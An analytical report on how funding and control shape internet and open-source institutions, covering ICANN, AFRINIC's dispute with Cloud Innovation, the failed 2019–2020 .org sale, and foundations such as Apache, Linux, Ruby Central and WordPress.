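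ICANN was less successful at representing internet users. Under an early plan, users would elect nine of its 19 directors. In October 2000 ICANN held an online election for five of them, one per world region. About 158,000 people signed up and 34,000 voted. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, a persistent critic of ICANN, and Europeans chose Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

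ICANN never held another public election. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that a worldwide vote could not be representative and might let a determined faction take over. Critics replied that the board was getting rid of directors it disliked. Auerbach had to sue to see ICANN's records, and won that summer. New bylaws in December 2002 abolished the elected seats. Today a nominating committee chooses eight of the 16 voting directors. Groups representing address registries, national domains, generic domains and users choose seven, and the chief executive has the last seat.

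The US government kept a final say over changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com. It planned to give up this role by 2000 but kept it for another 16 years. In 2014 it offered to give it up, provided no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. Its contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a judge refused four US states' request to keep it in force.

When the US government's contract with ICANN ended, no outside body could threaten to give ICANN's work to another organisation. The government's role passed to the Empowered Community, which consists of four groups representing address registries, national domains, generic domains and users, plus a committee of governments. It has legal powers under California law, and using most of them requires the support of three or four of the five groups, with no more than one objecting.

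| Power since 2016 | Use up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formally appoint every director except the chief executive | Routine |
| Remove a director or recall the whole board | No known use |
| Approve changes to the Fundamental Bylaws and articles | Several approvals, most recently in July 2026 |
| Approve a sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets | No known use |
| Reject budgets, plans and ordinary bylaw changes | No known rejection |
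| Challenge the board through reconsideration or independent review | No known use |
| Reject decisions on reviewing or moving the root-zone work | No known use |
| Inspect records and demand an investigation | No known use |

Appointment to ICANN's board is a formality once a group has chosen its director. At-Large, the users' group, picked Justine Chew in February 2026, and ICANN's *Announcement of the Results of the At-Large Seat 15 Director Selection* (2026) said the choice would then go to the Empowered Community for formal appointment.

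The Empowered Community's power to approve ICANN bylaw changes has been tested only in easy cases. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) records that four of the five groups approved the latest amendments and does not list the governments' committee among them. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* explains that the changes concerned reviews of the root-zone work. The NRO, the address registries' joint body, supported the amendments after finding no substantive concerns among its members.

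Blocking the ICANN board is possible in principle. After the board approved its 2026 budgets and plans, the ASO, the address registries' group within ICANN, gave notice that any individual could petition until 1 June to have them rejected. The threat of rejection may make directors more careful, but no serious conflict has tested the power to block them. In 2020, the board itself refused to approve the sale of the .org registry.

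### Who pays ICANN

Nearly all of ICANN's money comes from the industry it supervises. A registry, which runs a domain such as .com, pays ICANN about 25 cents a year for each name, and the registrar that sells the name pays about another 20 cents, so ICANN's income grows when people register more names. Both companies can pass the cost to the customer.

Verisign, which bought Network Solutions and runs .com, is ICANN's largest payer. It pays about $40 million a year in registry fees on roughly 160 million .com names, more than a quarter of ICANN's income of around $150 million. Registrars pay about $32 million more in fees on the same names.

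In 2020 ICANN agreed that Verisign could raise the wholesale price of a .com name by up to 7% in four of the next six years, despite thousands of public objections. By late 2024 the price had risen from $7.85 to $10.26. Verisign also promised ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. ICANN's decision looks like the influence that Pfeffer and Salancik would expect from a large payer, but the US government had accepted the same increases in 2018 under its separate agreement with Verisign, and ICANN said that regulating prices was not its job.

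ICANN depends on Verisign but has not been captured by it, because Verisign cannot appoint a majority of ICANN's board. Verisign also depends on ICANN, since it earns most of its revenue from .com, the largest domain, and needs ICANN's contract to run it. ICANN has kept names and addresses in a single worldwide system that no one government controls, but it has done less to limit Verisign's power.

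### AFRINIC and the company that sued it

ICANN passes blocks of numeric addresses to five nonprofit regional registries, which distribute them to network operators. AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, has served Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005. Its members elect eight directors to its board. Blue Tech Wave, an outlet owned by a company that has fought AFRINIC, notes that members can also amend its constitution, approve major transactions and put it into liquidation.

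The trouble began with a shortage of IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address. IPv4 allows only about 3.7 billion usable addresses, and its replacement does not work directly with it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported in 2021 that the price of an IPv4 address had risen from about $8 in 2017 to $30. AFRINIC, the last registry with a large unused pool, still gave addresses to members for small administrative fees.

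The Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng registered his company, Cloud Innovation, in the Seychelles. It received 6,291,456 addresses from 2013 onwards, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. At the 2021 price they were worth about $189 million. The Internet Governance Project reported that the company paid AFRINIC about $10,000 a year and leased addresses for $2 to $3 each, mostly to customers in China. Leasing all of them at the lower price would bring in $12.6 million a year.

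In 2019 the anti-spam campaigner Ron Guilmette exposed an AFRINIC employee who had altered records to take control of addresses that Guilmette valued at more than $50 million. AFRINIC then started checking how members used their addresses. In June 2020 it told Cloud Innovation that the company's addresses were in use outside the countries the company had declared. In March 2021 AFRINIC threatened to end Cloud Innovation's membership and take back the addresses.

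AFRINIC relies on its agreement with Cloud Innovation, which limited the company's use of the addresses to the need stated in its application. A 2021 message on the mailing list of ARIN, the North American registry, argued that leasing them did not meet that need and that AFRINIC could reclaim them for African networks. More recently, CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* linked the company to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses detected outside the continent. That is good evidence of where the addresses are used, but it does not settle whether the contract forbade using them there.

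Cloud Innovation replied that the regional limit covered only addresses issued after March 2017, and that its own were older. It also objected to telling AFRINIC how its customers used the addresses, arguing that internet providers constantly move addresses between customers and could not ask permission for every change. The Internet Governance Project had some sympathy with this, because AFRINIC could have used the same clause against almost any member. But the Project called Cloud Innovation's response "legal terrorism" and criticised the court for freezing money before hearing detailed evidence.

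That freeze came in July 2021. A court had lifted an earlier injunction on a technical point, and the next day AFRINIC announced that it was ending Cloud Innovation's membership. The company returned to court, claimed $1.8 billion for damage to its reputation and won a new order protecting its addresses. The Supreme Court of Mauritius also provisionally froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts. By the end of the year, AFRINIC's *Court Cases* listed at least 30 proceedings, some brought by others.

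From 2022 AFRINIC had no functioning board. Techweez (2023) reported that in September 2023 the court granted Cloud Innovation's application and appointed a receiver to preserve the organisation and arrange elections. An appeal suspended the receivership until October 2024, when judges restored it. Cloud Innovation's barristers had argued that AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director, according to Wilberforce Chambers' *Receiver restored* (2024).

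### The annulled election of 2025

The receiver held an election in June 2025. ICANN and a Tanzanian providers' association challenged the arrangements because, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), they feared that Cloud Innovation had ties to the committee choosing the candidates. The court dismissed both challenges on 19 June, and the judge said that ICANN had not acted "reasonably and responsibly".

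The vote collapsed four days later. According to *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, one party claimed powers of attorney to vote for nearly half of AFRINIC's members. One member arrived to find a stranger already voting in its name. AFRINIC's rules let a member hold only five proxies, but ICANN (2025) noted that the organisers had accepted powers of attorney without any limit on their number. The receiver annulled the election on 25 June.

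Cloud Innovation asked the court in July to dissolve AFRINIC. In a statement reprinted in Durston (2025), *Cloud Innovation calls for AFRINIC wind-up after ‘impossible’ election standards*, the company argued that AFRINIC could never hold a valid election if "a single disputed vote" could void one. It said that a supervised closure would be safer than a sudden collapse, and that another body could take over the records. ICANN answered that the receiver himself had referred to more than one suspect power of attorney, and accused Cloud Innovation of trying to gain control of AFRINIC for commercial reasons.

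Three years earlier, Lu (2022) wrote in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* that he opposed AFRINIC's leaders, not the institution. His company's petition is hard to reconcile with that position, though the company says it lost hope of reform only after the annulment.

The prime minister of Mauritius then made AFRINIC a "declared company", which ISPA said would protect it from dissolution during a government investigation. In September 2025 members elected eight directors in an online vote without proxies or powers of attorney. The receiver asked to leave in October, but Cloud Innovation objected. In March 2026 AFRINIC told members that it was still waiting for a judgment and that Cloud Innovation was also contesting the new board's election.

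AFRINIC survived the cost of all this, reporting revenue of $6.3 million for 2025, mainly from members, and $20.4 million in cash. Cloud Innovation's fee of about $10,000 would have been under 0.2% of that revenue, so its power came from the value of the addresses and its willingness to go to court, not from its fees. The June election also exposed a risk of member control that Lynn had warned about at ICANN. Someone who gathers enough votes can take over the board and, at AFRINIC, perhaps dissolve the organisation. AFRINIC nearly lost control of its board this way, but no single member is known to have gained a majority.

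By late 2026 AFRINIC was working again, though still under supervision. The board needed the receiver's consent when it appointed Mike Silber, a South African telecoms lawyer, as chief executive from January 2027, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026). In November members met in Cape Town to discuss address policy, as Tredger's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (2026) reported.

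AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation also disputed an entry on the Mauritius company register. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reported that Cloud Innovation was listed in October as a full member, a status that could give it power over who becomes a director. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that the company was only a "resource member", one that holds addresses. The receiver has demanded the entry's removal.

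In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the case over AFRINIC's dissolution, according to AFRINIC (2026). An unnamed judge told CircleID that the petition should return to court in February 2027. ISPA fears that a liquidation could tie up the unallocated addresses or put them at risk. ICANN says the addresses are a public resource, not AFRINIC's property, so a liquidator could not sell them. Cloud Innovation tried to have them seized in 2021 and failed, but the court has not yet decided what would happen to them if AFRINIC closed.

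## The attempted sale of the .org registry, 2019 to 2020

The registry for .org, the domain that many charities use, came much closer to being sold than AFRINIC's addresses did. In November 2019 its nonprofit owner agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. The deal failed only because ICANN refused consent five and a half months later.

### Who owned .org and who lived on it

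Verisign ran .org until ICANN held a competition for it in 2002. The winner was the Internet Society, the charity that supports the IETF and whose stated mission is to promote the internet as "a force for good in society". In its bid, the Society made a more specific promise about .org, describing it as "the established home for non-commercial entities on the Internet", according to CircleID's *The .ORG Sale Is a Radical Departure* (2019). The Society then set up the Public Interest Registry (PIR), a Pennsylvania nonprofit that has run .org since 2003 under a contract with ICANN.

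The Society is PIR's only member and appoints its board. Local chapters, organisational members and the IETF choose the Society's trustees, who can revise its mission and could agree to sell PIR without asking those groups. The promise in the bid did not bind the trustees. The Society's chief executive, writing with the heads of PIR and the buyer, pointed out that the 2002 agreement with ICANN did not require .org's operator to be a nonprofit (Sullivan, 2020).

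The Public Interest Registry (PIR) charged registrars $9.93 a year for each of about 10.4 million .org names and passed its surplus to the Internet Society. The Society's *2019 Financial Statement* (2021) shows that $35.2 million of its $38.3 million in unrestricted revenue, or 92%, came from PIR. PIR's total payment was larger, at $67.5 million, up from $48.7 million in 2018, according to Murphy's *org made $97 million last year* (2020), which took the $67.5 million figure from PIR's tax return.

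### The price cap and the offer

PIR's old contract capped price increases at 10% a year. When ICANN proposed removing the cap, more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and six supported it. ICANN signed the new contract anyway on 30 June 2019 (Murphy, 2019, *org now has no price caps*). PIR said it had no specific plans to change its prices.

The buyer, Ethos Capital, had been formed about seven weeks earlier. Its advisers included Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, and another former ICANN executive was on its staff. No public evidence shows that ICANN removed the cap to help Ethos, but the change made PIR more valuable to any buyer.

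The Internet Society (2019) announced the sale on 13 November and disclosed the price on 29 November. Murphy (2020) described the deal's structure in *Secrets of the .org deal revealed, but much info remains private*. PIR would become a for-profit company, and Ethos would buy it through two new companies in Delaware. Banks would lend $360 million of the price, to be repaid from PIR's income.

### The argument for an endowment

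All the Society's trustees approved the sale except one, who had stepped aside from PIR matters. They had a serious argument. The Society got 92% of its revenue from one source and could lose nearly all of it at once, and an endowment was the obvious remedy. In the Internet Society's *The sale of PIR*, the board wrote that it would no longer depend on "one single revenue stream, from one company, in one industry". More than 1,000 other domains competed with .org, and the number of .org names was falling. Income from a portfolio of shares and bonds would not depend on the popularity of one domain or on a contract with ICANN.

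Richard Barnes, one of the trustees, argued in CircleID's *Why I Voted to Sell .ORG* (2019) that the sale would help the Society pursue its mission of protecting the internet and extending it to people without access. He thought this work mattered far more than leasing names, and that managing PIR took attention away from it. He also argued that PIR would benefit, because the Society's need for cash had limited what PIR could invest. Barnes calculated that even if Ethos raised prices by 10% every year for ten years, a name would cost only about $26.

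At common payout rates, the endowment would have provided more than the average income from .org over the previous six years, but less than the current income. Endowments commonly pay out 4% or 5% a year so that the rest can grow with inflation, which on $1.135 billion would be between $45 million and $57 million. EFF's *Questions ICANN Should Ask PIR About the .ORG Sale* (2020) put PIR's average payment over those six years at about $40 million, while the parties to the sale gave the current figure as $58 million.

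| PIR's yearly payment to the Society | Payout needed to match it |
|---|---|
| $40 million, six-year average (EFF) | 3.5% |
| $48.7 million, 2018 (Murphy) | 4.3% |
| $58 million, the parties' figure (Sullivan) | 5.1% |
| $67.5 million, 2019 (Murphy) | 5.9% |

The price was therefore reasonable relative to past income but rather low relative to the latest income. It might have been higher if the Society had invited other bids, as Domain Name Wire (2019) argued when the price became public.

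In *ISOC and the sale of .ORG*, the internet pioneer Huizer doubted that the Society needed rescuing. He thought moderate price rises could offset the roughly 3% of names that .org was losing each year and keep about $45 million a year coming in. The Society was also in a better position than most organisations with one large funder, because it owned that funder, PIR, which could not threaten to take its money elsewhere. The remaining risks were a collapse in demand and trouble with ICANN, though the ICANN contract presumed renewal. The Society could have reduced those risks without a sale, though more slowly, by saving part of the surplus each year.

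Other nonprofits would have paid for the Society's security. Karl Auerbach, the former ICANN director, replied to Barnes that increases of 10% a year would raise the price to about $175 after 30 years. Many of the charities he helped had hardly any money to spare. He thought the Society was telling them that its goals were better than theirs. This objection is harder to answer than Huizer's, because the Society had won .org by promising to run it for those organisations. It did not ask them about the sale, and its board later admitted that it had "not consulted openly".

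### What the loan would have cost per name

Sullivan and his co-signatories put the first year's interest at $24 million, which is $2.31 for each of the 10.4 million names, or 23% of the $9.93 price. PIR could afford it, since its operating income in 2019 was $60 million, according to Domain Name Wire.

Repaying the principal would have been harder. It was due in five years, so PIR would have had to set aside $72 million a year, or another $6.92 a name. Interest and repayment together would have come to $9.23 a name. That would have left 70 cents a name to run the registry, which was spending more than $3. PIR would have needed higher prices, new business or another loan at the end of the term.

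Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, tried the calculation with higher prices. CircleID's *NGO Community Urges ICANN to Exercise Independent Judgment* (2020) reports his finding that with annual rises of 10%, PIR would earn $380 million over the term and owe $480 million. Woodall assumed a starting income of $50 million. Starting from the $60 million PIR actually earned in 2019, the total would be about $467 million if costs stayed flat and nobody gave up a domain name. That would nearly cover what PIR owed, but leave nothing for taxes or for the investors who were putting in the other $775 million. The sellers answered that PIR could repay the debt "in a reasonable amount of time" and still invest in .org.

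### The promises

Ethos first promised informally to keep price rises to 10% a year on average. In February 2020, after months of criticism, it offered to write price limits into PIR's contract with ICANN. The draft published by ICANN (2020) set the maximum price at $9.93 × 1.10ⁿ, where n is the number of full years since 30 June 2019. Digital Watch's *PIR and Ethos update proposed public interest commitments for .org* lists the maximum as $10.92 in 2020 and $19.35 in 2026. The limit would have ended in June 2027, two years before the contract expired.

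The 10% annual price increase that Ethos presented as PIR's historical practice was only the old maximum. The Benton Institute's *Get ready for price hikes up to 10% annually* calculated that the price had risen by less than 5% a year since 2006.

Ethos also proposed a Stewardship Council, which could veto changes to PIR's rules on censorship and on the use of customers' data. PIR's board would choose the first members and could reject later ones, so the owner would have helped choose its own overseers. The commitments were not permanent, because PIR and ICANN could amend them by agreement, just as they had removed the price cap. Ethos eventually promised a public comment period before any amendment, but PIR and ICANN had removed the cap despite 3,000 comments opposing the change.

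### How the sale failed

By March 2020 more than 25,000 people and 839 organisations had signed a letter against the sale. Members of Congress and United Nations human rights experts had also raised concerns. ICANN had been questioning PIR since December and kept extending its own deadline.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded information from ICANN in January, and on 15 April he told it to refuse the sale. In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Becerra (2020) objected to the loan, the secrecy about investors and Ethos's lack of a track record. He also asked why the Society had not held a competitive sale, and why PIR could not make the promised improvements as a nonprofit. ICANN's board had planned to decide that week, but according to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's Attorney General problem* (2020), it abruptly took the item off its agenda and moved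 the deadline to 4 May.

On 30 April 2020, ICANN's board refused to approve the sale. It said the debt would serve the Society, Ethos and the investors, but do nothing for PIR or its users (ICANN, *Approved Board Resolutions*, 2020). It also doubted that the council would be independent, and did not want to have to enforce the new promises. Two directors voted against the refusal. One of them, Avri Doria, wrote that PIR and Ethos had met the contract's conditions and offered more than it required (Domain Incite, *ICANN dissenter explains why she wanted .org sale approved*).

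### The check that worked

ICANN's power to block the sale came from section 7.5 of PIR's contract, which required ICANN's written approval for a change of control and barred it from withholding approval unreasonably. Clauses like this let ICANN make sure that a new owner can run a registry, but they were poorly suited to deciding whether a charity should sell its main asset. Sullivan (2020) complained in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On* that ICANN had acted as a regulator. Past practice supported his complaint, since ICANN had readily approved other changes of ownership. But none of those had involved so large a registry, and this sale would also have turned a nonprofit into an indebted company. No court ever ruled on whether the refusal was reasonable.

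Becerra used a power meant for protecting charitable purposes on ICANN, the buyer's and seller's contracting partner. The Society had its headquarters in Virginia and PIR was a Pennsylvania nonprofit, but Becerra could put pressure on the deal because ICANN happened to be a California charity. ICANN said his letter was only one of its reasons for refusing. The cancelled vote suggests that the letter mattered a great deal, although the board's doubts about the loan and the council could have justified a refusal without it.

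Pennsylvania's safeguard designed for this situation required PIR to get a court's approval before becoming a for-profit company, and the state's attorney general was reviewing the plan. ICANN voted before that process finished, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped the sale. ICANN treated the missing approval as another reason to refuse, and left PIR free to apply again if it got the approval.

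The outcome made some of ICANN's supporters uneasy. The US government had given up its oversight of ICANN in 2016, but now Becerra, an official of one US state, had put pressure on a body that serves the whole world. CircleID's *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (2020) quotes Jonathan Zuck's warning that giving way to Becerra would set "a bad precedent for the future".

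### .org since the refusal

PIR kept its price at $9.93 for another six years. It raised the price to $11.00 on 1 June 2026, the first increase since 2016, according to Domain Name Wire's *Org prices to increase on June 1* (2026). Ethos's proposed limit would have allowed $17.59 then and $19.35 from 30 June. On 10.4 million names, the difference between $11.00 and $19.35 is about $87 million a year, though Ethos might not have charged the maximum.

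The price of .info suggests that it would have come close. ICANN removed the price caps on .info and .org in the same year, and the wholesale price of .info then rose every year, from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025 (Murphy, *Namecheap scores win in .org price-cap lawsuit*, 2024, and a later report by Murphy). The .info registry was a for-profit company throughout and now belongs to Ethos. Verisign likewise took every price increase that its .com contract allowed between 2018 and 2024 (webhosting.today, *Verisign starts a four-year .com price cycle*, 2026).

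PIR's restraint on prices has been voluntary. The registrar Namecheap challenged the removal of the price caps, and in December 2022 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by leaving the decision to staff and failing to explain it. ICANN commissioned an economist's report and then decided against restoring the caps. In 2025 a California court declined to order ICANN to negotiate for their return. Inflation may justify PIR's 2026 price increase, but higher payments to its largest supplier did not cause the increase. A Domain Name Wire reader, citing tax filings, noted that PIR paid its technical operator about $38 million in 2016 and $10.5 million in 2024.

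PIR has kept its mission, and .org still has a nonprofit owner. The Society still depends on PIR, which supplied $58 million of its $66.2 million in revenue in 2025, or 88%, according to News Ghana's *Internet Society report says 6 billion now online*. The Society now has some investments outside the domain business. The Internet Society's *Minutes from a Joint Meeting* show that the Connected Giving Foundation, which the Society created to hold PIR briefly before passing it to Ethos, has its own portfolio.

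The day after the refusal, Sullivan said that PIR was not for sale "now" and that the Society would resist any suggestion that it should be. Later trustees can change that policy. A new sale would again need approval from ICANN, and from Pennsylvania if PIR became a for-profit company.

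## Open-source foundations paid for by industry, from 1999

An open-source foundation is a nonprofit that holds the name, servers and bank account of one or more software projects. It has less to sell than the Internet Society had, because the licence already lets anyone copy the code. Companies that depend on the code still want a say over its name and next version, and most of the larger foundations rely on those companies' money. The Apache Software Foundation accepts their money but gives them no votes in return. The Linux Foundation charges for membership, and the most expensive tier includes a seat on the board.

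### Apache: money without votes

The volunteers behind the Apache web server incorporated the Apache Software Foundation in Delaware in 1999. It is a charity whose mission is to provide software "for the public good", and it now supports about 350 projects, according to FOSS Force (2026). Under its bylaws, either the board or the members can change the rules if they first try to give members 15 days' notice.

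To join the Apache Software Foundation, a candidate needs a nomination from an existing member and approval from a majority of members. Each member has one vote. The members elect the board every year and can dismiss the whole board without giving a reason. The foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) reports 1,188 members, who elected nine directors. The bylaws allow "a person or entity" to join, but in practice the members are individuals.

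Sponsors of the Apache Software Foundation get publicity. According to the foundation's *Our Sponsorship Program*, a Platinum sponsor pays $125,000 a year for a logo at the top of a page of thanks, a joint press release and conference discounts. Bronze sponsors pay $6,000. Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft have all been Platinum sponsors, according to the foundation's *Our Sponsors*.

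A company could still gain power through its employees, because the rules on members and directors do not limit how many may work for one employer. A members' meeting requires a third of the membership, or 396 people, and 199 of them can carry an ordinary motion. Apache elected 45 new members in its 2026 financial year. If one company's employees filled all 45 places every year, the company would need more than four years to collect 199 votes, and the other members would have to keep approving its candidates.

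Apache's revenue that year was $3.87 million and its expenses were $2.51 million. In April the Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced a gift of $1.5 million from Anthropic. If that year's accounts include the whole gift, it made up 39% of revenue, whereas a Platinum sponsor provides about 6% in an ordinary year. Without the gift, Apache would have had an operating loss of about $136,000, after a loss of $198,000 the year before.

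FOSS Force asked whether Anthropic was paying back the open-source world or buying goodwill. It also noted that most gifts to Apache go into a general fund, which makes it harder for a donor to favour one project. Anthropic's gift has a narrower purpose. A day after announcing it, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) said the money would start a Responsible AI Initiative, which aims to raise $10 million and run for at least three years. The initiative will give Apache's projects access to AI models, and other AI companies may contribute money or models.

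Raising $10 million over three years would bring in $3.3 million a year, more than Apache's current total spending. Anthropic has no vote, and Apache ended the year with about $6 million in cash and reserves, enough to cover more than two years of spending. Apache could therefore refuse an unwelcome request. Refusing would become harder if Apache hired staff and built services that only AI companies were willing to pay for.

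Apache's independence has also kept it poor. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Sponsorship 2026* (2026) puts the cost of running its services at roughly $5,000 per project per year. In 2021 researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, an Apache program that most Java applications use to keep logs. The flaw potentially affected billions of devices, and volunteers were responsible for fixing it. Apache later paid a manager to handle security reports.

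Apache has kept to its mission. Its projects remain free to use, many large companies depend on them, and no sponsor can appoint a director. It could sell its trademarks, but the buyer could not withdraw the code already released.

### The Linux Foundation: seats for the largest members

The Linux Foundation took its present form in 2007, when two industry groups merged. It employs Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads work on the kernel, the core of the operating system. The bylaws it adopted in March 2024 commit it to "support, promote, protect and standardize Linux and other open source software" (Linux Foundation, 2024). A majority of directors can dissolve the foundation, and can also change the bylaws without asking the members, unless the change would take away a membership class's vote.

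It is a trade association, and its member companies choose most of its directors. Each Platinum member appoints one director, up to a maximum of 20, and may replace that person at any time. Gold members elect three directors and Silver members elect one. The board may appoint up to five at-large directors, who must always be fewer than the companies' directors. With every seat filled, Platinum members' appointees would hold 20 of 29.

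| | Apache Software Foundation | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Trade association |
| Latest annual revenue | $3.9 million (2026 financial year) | $311 million (2025 forecast) |
| Highest annual fee | $125,000 | $500,000 (2020 schedule) |
| What that fee buys | Publicity | Publicity and a board seat, if one is free |
| Who chooses directors | 1,188 individual members | Mostly Platinum companies |
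| Limit on one company | None on members' employers | Two directors per corporate group |
| Who can change the bylaws | Board or members | Board, with one exception |

The Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) sets these fees, along with $100,000 for Gold members and between $5,000 and $20,000 for Silver members. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 23 people on the board page, 18 of them beside a company's name. The companies include Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

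These seats cost little relative to the foundation's budget. Twenty Platinum fees would come to $10 million, or 3.2% of forecast revenue (0.16% each), yet they would buy more than two-thirds of the board. The same companies also pay for particular projects, events and training, but the foundation does not publish each company's total, so the largest payer's share is unknown. Even a Platinum member that paid only the basic fee would have a vote, while Anthropic may have supplied 39% of Apache's revenue and has none. In Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, a payer's power comes from the organisation's dependence on it, but the Linux Foundation's bylaws grant that power directly.

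Company directors on the board do not make the projects' technical decisions, which are governed by each project's own charter. The executive director may not work for a member. The board could not sell Linux, because thousands of contributors and their employers own the copyright in the kernel, which is licensed under the GPL, and Torvalds owns the Linux trademark. It could sell other projects' names. The kernel is now a small part of the foundation's work, accounting for $8.4 million (3%) of the $285 million it expected to spend in 2025.

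The technology companies that control the foundation set it up to serve them, so their control is not capture. Its mission against concentrated power is only to prevent any one company from controlling shared software, and it has broadly kept to that mission.

### The end of elections by individuals

The Linux Foundation's bylaws once gave individuals a small part in choosing its board by letting classes of non-corporate supporters recommend or appoint at-large directors. The board removed that provision on 15 January 2016, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*.

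The developer Matthew Garrett, then a director of the Free Software Foundation, drew attention to the change. LWN reported that it came shortly after Karen Sandler, head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, said she would stand for the Linux Foundation's board. The Linux Foundation had also renamed its individual members "supporters" and dropped the promise that they could vote and stand for election. The Conservancy was paying for a lawsuit that accused VMware, a member of the Linux Foundation, of violating the GPL. Garrett suspected from the timing that the lawsuit was behind the change, but he had no direct evidence of the board's motive.

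Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, replied in a statement that the board's structure had not changed, with the same directors and the same ratio of company to community seats. The board had kept the two community directors, Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, as at-large directors, and kernel developers would continue to choose another director. Zemlin said the new process matched that of other leading organisations, and condemned sexist attacks on Sandler.

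Zemlin's reply was accurate about who sat on the board that month, but Garrett had objected to how the board would choose future directors. Neither Augustin nor Garbee is on the 2025 list. Kernel developers are still represented because the 2024 bylaws reserve one at-large seat for a representative of their Technical Advisory Board. The directors appoint that representative on the advisory board's advice. Other individuals have no vote. One commenter on LWN's report said the board would have aroused less suspicion if it had announced the proposal and its reasons beforehand.

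The change mattered most for licence enforcement. Members that use Linux in their products compete with each other, but many share an interest in avoiding lawsuits over the GPL. A director elected by individuals could have argued for enforcement, even though she would have lost any vote.

### What the studies measured

Javier Cánovas Izquierdo and Jordi Cabot compared the activities and governance of 89 open-source foundations in *The Role of Foundations in Open Source Projects* (2018). Most provided legal, financial and promotional help and left development to the projects. A rule about board seats may therefore have little effect on the code, because the people who write and review it make most of the technical decisions.

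OpenStack, a set of programs for running a cloud service, offers a way to find out who those people are. Its foundation, now called the OpenInfra Foundation, has individual members, like Apache, and Gold and Platinum corporate members, like the Linux Foundation. OpenStack's code is in many separate repositories, each with a public record of changes. In *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022), Yuxia Zhang and colleagues matched contributors to employers and applied an economic measure of market dominance to each repository.

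They found that more than 73% of OpenStack's repositories had a single dominant company at some point. In each version of OpenStack, about a quarter of the participating companies dominated at least one repository. Dominated repositories were also less likely to survive. This does not prove that dominance causes projects to fail, because in one of the patterns they identified, a company was left alone after the others had gone, so decline may have caused the dominance. A project can have many companies on its foundation's board and still depend on one of them for its code.

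Companies also leave. In another study, Zhang and colleagues examined 18 versions of OpenStack and found that about 12% of the companies contributing to one version had left by the next. In later versions, more companies left than joined.

Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle studied what happened after Meta gave up control of PyTorch, its software for building AI models, by transferring it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. They found that Meta contributed less afterwards and outside companies contributed more, especially chip makers, which need PyTorch to run well on their hardware. Companies that only used PyTorch did not respond in the same way. Neutral governance seems to attract companies whose own products depend on the project's direction, as OpenTofu and Valkey also suggest.

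### Ruby Central and the RubyGems repositories

Ruby Central is an American charity that organises conferences for users of the programming language Ruby and runs RubyGems.org, the service from which they download shared code packages. Its board chooses its own members, and companies that rely on Ruby provide much of its money. Volunteers and paid maintainers had developed RubyGems and Bundler, the tools that install the packages, in repositories that predated much of Ruby Central's involvement, and nobody had clearly settled who owned them.

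In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of the repositories and removed the long-standing maintainers' access. It said it had to protect users against attacks through the packages they install, and that its own staff would control access while it drew up formal agreements.

The developer Joel Drapper gave a different account. He reported that the software company Sidekiq had withdrawn $250,000 a year in funding over the choice of a conference speaker, leaving Ruby Central more dependent on the shopping platform Shopify. Shopify, he said, then demanded the takeover and threatened to stop its own funding. Freedom Dumlao, a Ruby Central director, acknowledged that the charity had faced a deadline to tighten its controls or lose money it needed. Both accounts describe a threat to funding, but they differ on whether a sponsor wanted the maintainers removed.

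Some of the former maintainers set up a rival package server, gem.coop, that October. Later that month Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby, announced that the language's core team would take over the repositories. Ruby Central would help manage them and continue to run RubyGems.org.

Sponsors did not need board seats to matter in this case, because losing one large sponsor had made the others more important. The maintainers' best protections were their ability to fork the tools and the core team's standing with Ruby's users, but neither restored their access to the service that almost every Ruby programmer uses by default.

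### The WordPress Foundation and its trademark

WordPress, a program for building websites, runs more than 40% of the web. Matt Mullenweg, one of its two founders, runs Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting. In 2010 he created the WordPress Foundation, a charity meant to keep the software free and its name out of any company's control, and Automattic gave it the WordPress trademark. The foundation immediately granted Automattic an exclusive, permanent and royalty-free licence to use the name commercially.

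The charity thus owned the trademark, but the company kept most of its commercial value. Mullenweg led Automattic and sat on the foundation's small board. He also personally owned WordPress.org, the site that supplies updates and plug-ins to WordPress users, so the foundation did not control the most important service either.

The arrangement drew little attention until Automattic quarrelled with WP Engine, a rival host. In September 2024 Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue for a trademark licence, either in money or in staff time spent on WordPress. The foundation revised its trademark policy to criticise WP Engine by name. When WP Engine refused to pay, Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org, which disrupted updates for its customers.

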